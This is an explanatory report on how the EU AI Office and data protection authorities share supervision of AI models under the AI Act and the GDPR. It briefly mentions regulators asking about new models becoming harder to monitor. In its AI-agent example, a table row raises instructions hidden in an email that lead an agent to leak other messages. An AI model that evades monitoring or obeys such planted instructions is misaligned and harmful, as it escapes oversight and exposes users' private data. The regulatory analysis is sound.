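On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

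In October, Virkkunen spoke about the information requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent them because it was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered. The topics Virkkunen listed closely match the August questions, so these may have been the same requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act generally does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market.

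In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

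By early December the Commission had not announced any of those steps. The publicly known requests all concern models, so there is no public sign that the Office has used its new powers over systems.

The Office's small technical staff may limit how much supervision it can do. The amended Act provides for the Office to have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. In cases about AI systems, it can also borrow experts from national authorities, if they agree, or ask those authorities to carry out inspections.

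### DPAs keep their GDPR powers

The AI Office has exclusive competence only under the AI Act. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific rules on using personal data to correct bias and to test systems in sandboxes. If OpenAI sold a CV-sorting tool built on its own model, the AI Office would check whether the tool met the AI Act's requirements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, as OpenAI's lead authority under the GDPR, could still investigate OpenAI's use of applicants' data and order it to stop. Another DPA might handle a complaint about an employer that used the tool.

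Wiewiórowski likewise told members of parliament that DPAs keep all their powers over personal data in AI systems, including systems that are not high-risk. The joint opinion also describes DPAs as the main supervisors when companies use sensitive data to look for bias, even though it is the AI Act that permits this use.

The Office may use information from an Article 75 investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act. A DPA therefore cannot count on reusing the Office's file as evidence in a GDPR case and may have to ask the company for the same documents itself.

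### Is the Commission the right supervisor?

The case for central supervision is mainly practical. The Commission alone already enforces the rules for models, and the European Parliament and Council expected supervision to be more coherent if the Commission also handled systems from the same developer. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the cause could be the model or the software around it, and one supervisor can examine both. A single supervisor also avoids 27 interpretations of the rules for a product that is identical across the EU. Central supervision also helps because many governments were late to name their own authorities.

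The concern is that the Commission is not an independent regulator. The AI Office is one of its departments, and the Commission also proposes laws, negotiates with foreign governments and promotes the European AI industry. In November 2026, the Office briefed an advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work at the same meeting. Around the same time, the Commission was questioning two American companies while trying to win US support for global AI rules. There is no evidence that promoting industry or negotiating with foreign governments has influenced a case, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such influence.

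There are safeguards. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, the Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, and the Court can review its fines. The Commission has enforced competition law against large companies for decades under a similar arrangement.

These safeguards seem adequate for an ordinary chatbot or hiring tool. They are less convincing for police, border and election systems, where Article 74(8) requires national supervisors to be completely independent. A national ministry could not supervise the supplier of such a system, but the Commission can if the supplier also developed the underlying model. The legislators could have avoided this by excluding all Article 74(8) systems from the Office's competence, as they did for the courts.

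## How do the authorities work together when both laws apply to one AI system?

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR as it was, with two exceptions. Developers may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. In a sandbox, they may reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest such as health care. Otherwise, a company whose AI system uses personal data must comply with both laws in full, and a system that meets every requirement of the AI Act can still break the GDPR.

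The article specifies which laws apply, but not how to apply both to the same data. Once the high-risk duties start, an employer with a CV-sorting tool will have to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR allows the employer to keep applicants' data only for as long as it needs them, but doesn't set a number of months. A market surveillance authority could therefore fault the employer for deleting a log that a DPA thinks it should have deleted sooner.

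Human oversight raises a similar problem. Under the AI Act, the tool's developer must build it so that a person can oversee it. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A CV-sorting tool could therefore have every oversight feature the AI Act requires and still put the employer in breach of the GDPR if recruiters always follow its ranking.

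Fazlioglu (2026), writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists nine areas where the two laws overlap, including security, impact assessments and enforcement.

### What the AI Act requires authorities to share

The main formal link is Article 77. It gives rights to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and each government has to publish a list of them. Ireland's list has nine, including the Data Protection Commission (DPC). A DPA can hold these rights even if its government gave it no market surveillance role. Since the 2026 amendment, a request works roughly like this:

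1. The DPA sends the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for documentation on a high-risk system that it needs for its own work.
2. The market surveillance authority gives it access, and gets the documents from the company first if necessary.
3. If the documents don't show whether the company broke the law on fundamental rights, the DPA can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. That authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the DPA closely.

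Under the original text, the DPA could ask the company for the documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The new route spares companies duplicate requests, but a slow market surveillance authority can now delay a DPA's case. The DPA can partly avoid such delays because it can still use its GDPR powers to demand information directly from a company. The right to request tests may be more valuable, since few DPAs could test a complex AI system on their own.

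Article 77 will be of little use before December 2027, because it covers documents that companies create or keep under the AI Act, and most duties for high-risk systems start only then. Companies may never create these documents for older systems that are not subject to those duties.

Market surveillance authorities also have duties towards the bodies on the list. If an authority evaluates a risky system and finds a threat to fundamental rights, it must inform the relevant bodies and cooperate fully with them. It must also send them reports of serious incidents that involve a breach of those rights. After consulting them, it can order changes to a high-risk system that meets all the Act's requirements but is still dangerous. Police must notify both the market surveillance authority and the DPA each time they use live face recognition in public.

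At EU level, the only permanent link between the two sets of authorities is the EDPS's observer seat on the AI Board. The Board can invite others, including the EDPB, when a topic concerns them.

None of these rules covers a disagreement between two authorities. The closest precedent is a competition case against Meta, in which Germany's competition authority relied on GDPR breaches. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that it could do so under certain conditions. The authority had to check whether a DPA had already decided on the same conduct, and it could not depart from any such decision, although it could draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it was in doubt, or if a DPA was still investigating, it had to consult the DPA. If it got no answer within a reasonable time, it could continue its own investigation.

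The ruling rests on the general duty of EU and national authorities to cooperate in good faith, so it probably applies to AI Act supervisors too. If it does, a market surveillance authority that considers a CV-sorting tool's training data unlawful under the GDPR would have to ask the DPA before relying on that view.

### The letters of 2024

The AI Office and the EDPB began discussing cooperation soon after the EDPB's July 2024 statement on the role of DPAs. On 29 August, at the request of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission wrote to the EDPB about the statement and expressed interest in a coordinated approach.

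The EDPB's chair, Talus, replied to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, on 6 November. *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement* (Talus, 2024) supported setting up "appropriate mechanisms" for cooperation between the EDPB, the AI Office and the AI Board. Most of its concrete proposals were meetings. Talus invited Sioli to the EDPB's December plenary and the AI Office to a technical meeting on 21 November about the EDPB's coming opinion on AI models, and offered to present that opinion to the AI Board in the first half of 2025. The EDPB had also started on guidelines about how the two laws interact and, Talus said, would welcome a discussion with Sioli's team.

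The letter also included a reminder to the AI Office about Article 74(8), the rule on independent supervisors for police, border and justice systems. The Office could do little about this directly, because governments choose those supervisors.

Representatives of the AI Office joined an EDPB plenary to discuss future collaboration, according to JD Supra. The most important result of the exchange was the guidelines. It created no permanent body or procedure.

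### The joint guidelines

By October 2025 the guidelines had become a joint project of the EDPB and the AI Office, according to an EDPB announcement on the Croatian DPA's website, AZOP's *DMA and GDPR*. A joint text helps companies because the Commission could hardly enforce the AI Act in a way that contradicts a reading of the two laws it had endorsed. It also requires the Commission and the EDPB to agree. MLex's *EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay* reported that they decided to "closely cooperate" after a period of tension.

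The expected date for the guidelines has slipped repeatedly. In November 2025, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, expected them early the next year (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS promised them "later this year". In March, an EU official said a draft would be released for consultation within months, regardless of what happened to the amendments to the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). The amendments took effect in July, and no draft seems to have appeared by early December.

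Most of what is known about the guidelines' content comes from a conference in Dublin, where EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė said they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Roccia reported in June, in *A view from Brussels*, that the guidelines might let organisations combine two assessments in one document. One is the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which organisations must carry out before risky uses of personal data. The other is the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, must carry out. Pažereckaitė said that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a data protection assessment too, but that the reverse is not always true.

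A combined assessment would save work and give a DPA and a market surveillance authority the same document, which might reveal disagreements earlier. The reported topics don't include how the authorities should divide a case, though the guidelines may still cover that.

The EDPB's guidelines on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR give an idea of how long the rest may take. The board adopted a first version in September 2025 and received 33 responses to its consultation, which it summarised in a report (EDPB, 2026). Public authorities that responded wanted to avoid conflicting enforcement. The final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026), followed on 17 September 2026, a year after the first. At that pace, even a draft published this month would become final around the time the main high-risk duties start in December 2027.

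### Why authorities cannot simply share their files

Guidelines can help authorities interpret the laws consistently, but they don't give one authority access to another's evidence. Investigators collect trade secrets, security details and personal data, which the law generally requires them to keep confidential. DPAs can share such material with each other under the GDPR's cooperation rules, but those rules don't extend to regulators in other fields.

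The AI Act partly fills the gap. Article 77 lets a DPA obtain documentation on high-risk systems, and the amended version also requires the DPA and the market surveillance authority to help each other. The Act helps less in cases outside the high-risk category, and the AI Office may still use information from an Article 75 investigation only for AI Act purposes.

In July 2026 the EDPB's members met in Dublin and called on the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information. The EDPB (2026) also said that complaints were becoming more numerous and complex, partly because of AI. Talus mentioned "practical challenges" to MLex (Figueiredo, 2026, *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says*). On 12 November the EDPB wrote to the Commission on the same subject. Even if the Commission agrees,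 Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law, which usually takes more than a year.

In the meantime, the EDPB has produced a model contract that a DPA can use to negotiate with any other authority, choosing the clauses that suit it. The draft, *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* (2026), is dated 7 July. The EDPB published the final version on 2 December, after consulting other regulators for twelve weeks. The table shows what the July draft offered for some common problems.

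| Problem | What an agreement can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint reaches the wrong authority | Have the authority refer it to the right one | Change which authority is competent |
| Two authorities investigate the same product | Require them to consult each other, or set up a joint team | Produce one joint decision |
| One authority has evidence that the other needs | Set a procedure for sharing what the law already lets them share | Lift a legal duty of confidentiality |
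| An authority lacks expertise | Arrange training and exchanges of staff | Provide extra money |

The consultation clause largely copies the Meta ruling but makes the duty mutual, so a DPA would also have to respect an earlier decision by the AI Act supervisor. The clause is probably the most useful part of the template because it would settle in advance what two authorities should do when their cases overlap.

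The template is mainly for agreements between two authorities, but the draft also allows many signatories. In Ireland, where about 15 authorities enforce the AI Act, the DPC might need either more than a dozen agreements or a single one with many signatories.

The first practical test could come in recruitment. On 10 November the EDPB chose AI in hiring as the theme of its next coordinated action, according to the CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*. In these actions, DPAs in many countries examine the same topic. Past actions have each taken about a year, so DPAs will probably question employers about CV-sorting tools in 2027, before market surveillance authorities can enforce the high-risk duties. The DPAs' findings would be useful to those authorities, but without a clearer legal basis for sharing them, the DPAs may be able to pass on only general findings.

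### Two fines for the same conduct

A company that built a face recognition database by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet would risk the highest level of fine under both laws. The AI Act has banned such databases since February 2025. In 2024, the Dutch DPA fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR over a database of this kind.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. This rule, known as *ne bis in idem*, also covers administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, as fines of this size very likely are. It applies only if both cases concern the same company and the same facts, and only once the decision in one of them is final. If a DPA fines an employer for misusing applicants' data and a market surveillance authority fines the developer of the CV-sorting tool for poor testing, neither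 has been punished twice.

The leading case is about post. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its system of rebates, and the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million over the same rebates. After a court annulled the first fine for good, bpost argued that the second could not stand. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the law can allow two sets of proceedings on the same facts if:

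- the two laws pursue different legitimate aims;
- clear rules let the company foresee both proceedings, and that the authorities will coordinate;
- the authorities do coordinate, and run their cases close together in time;
- the penalties taken together are in proportion to the seriousness of the offence.

No court seems to have applied this test to the GDPR and the AI Act yet. The two laws' aims differ enough to meet the first condition. When setting a fine under the AI Act, authorities must consider fines that the company has already received under other laws for the same activity. DPAs have some room to do this too. In the last step of the five-step method for GDPR fines that the EDPB proposed in September 2026, a DPA asks whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

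Coordination between the authorities is the weak point. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million over manipulated diesel engines. German prosecutors later fined the company €1 billion, and that fine became final while Volkswagen was still fighting the Italian one in court. In 2023 the Court of Justice saw no sign that the authorities had coordinated, and held that the Italian fine could not stand if both cases concerned the same facts. So if a DPA and an AI Act supervisor can't share enough information about their cases, one of them may lose its fine, possibly the larger one.

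### An example: AI agents that read private messages

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) made a statement about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, such as answering email, and need access to their accounts to do so. Besides the promises not to train models on private messages, the DPC obtained commitments from several companies not to train on sensitive data, such as health information. Talks about sensitive data continue.

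The DPC was especially concerned about people who write to someone who uses an AI agent. These people probably don't know that the agent exists or that it can read their messages. The DPC got these commitments through talks, without announcing a formal decision or a fine. It did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so outsiders can't check them, but it said it would take further action where necessary.

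No AI Act authority has announced an examination of these issues, so the rest of this example is analysis. If one of the companies built its agent on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model. The Office would normally supervise only the model if a start-up built its agent on another company's model.

| Question | Data protection authority | AI Act authority |
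|---|---|---|
| Did the company train its model on private messages? | Whether the training was lawful | Whether the company's public summary of its training data is accurate (AI Office) |
| Does the agent read messages from people who don't use it? | Whether the company has a legal ground and informs people properly | Probably nothing, unless a ban applies |
| Does the agent write to people who think it is human? | Whether the use of their data is fair and transparent | Whether the company designed the agent to identify itself as AI |
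| Could instructions hidden in an email make the agent leak other messages? | Whether the company protects personal data well enough | Whether the developer of a highly capable model assessed and reduced systemic risks (AI Office) |
| Does an employer use the agent to rate its staff? | Whether the employer may use their data in this way | Whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, from December 2027 |

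The AI Act's transparency rules started to apply in August 2026, as Mätzler notes, so an authority could already ask whether an agent identifies itself. But those rules protect people who interact with an AI system, and someone whose message an agent only reads does not interact with it. The DPC worried most about these people, who have to rely almost entirely on data protection law.

The AI Office could be more useful in checking whether the companies keep their promises, because it can demand their records of where a model's training data came from. If it found private messages among the data, it could act against a false training summary under the AI Act, but it might not be able to give the evidence to the DPC. A fine for the false summary would probably not prevent a GDPR fine for the training, because misdescribing the data and training on them are different acts.
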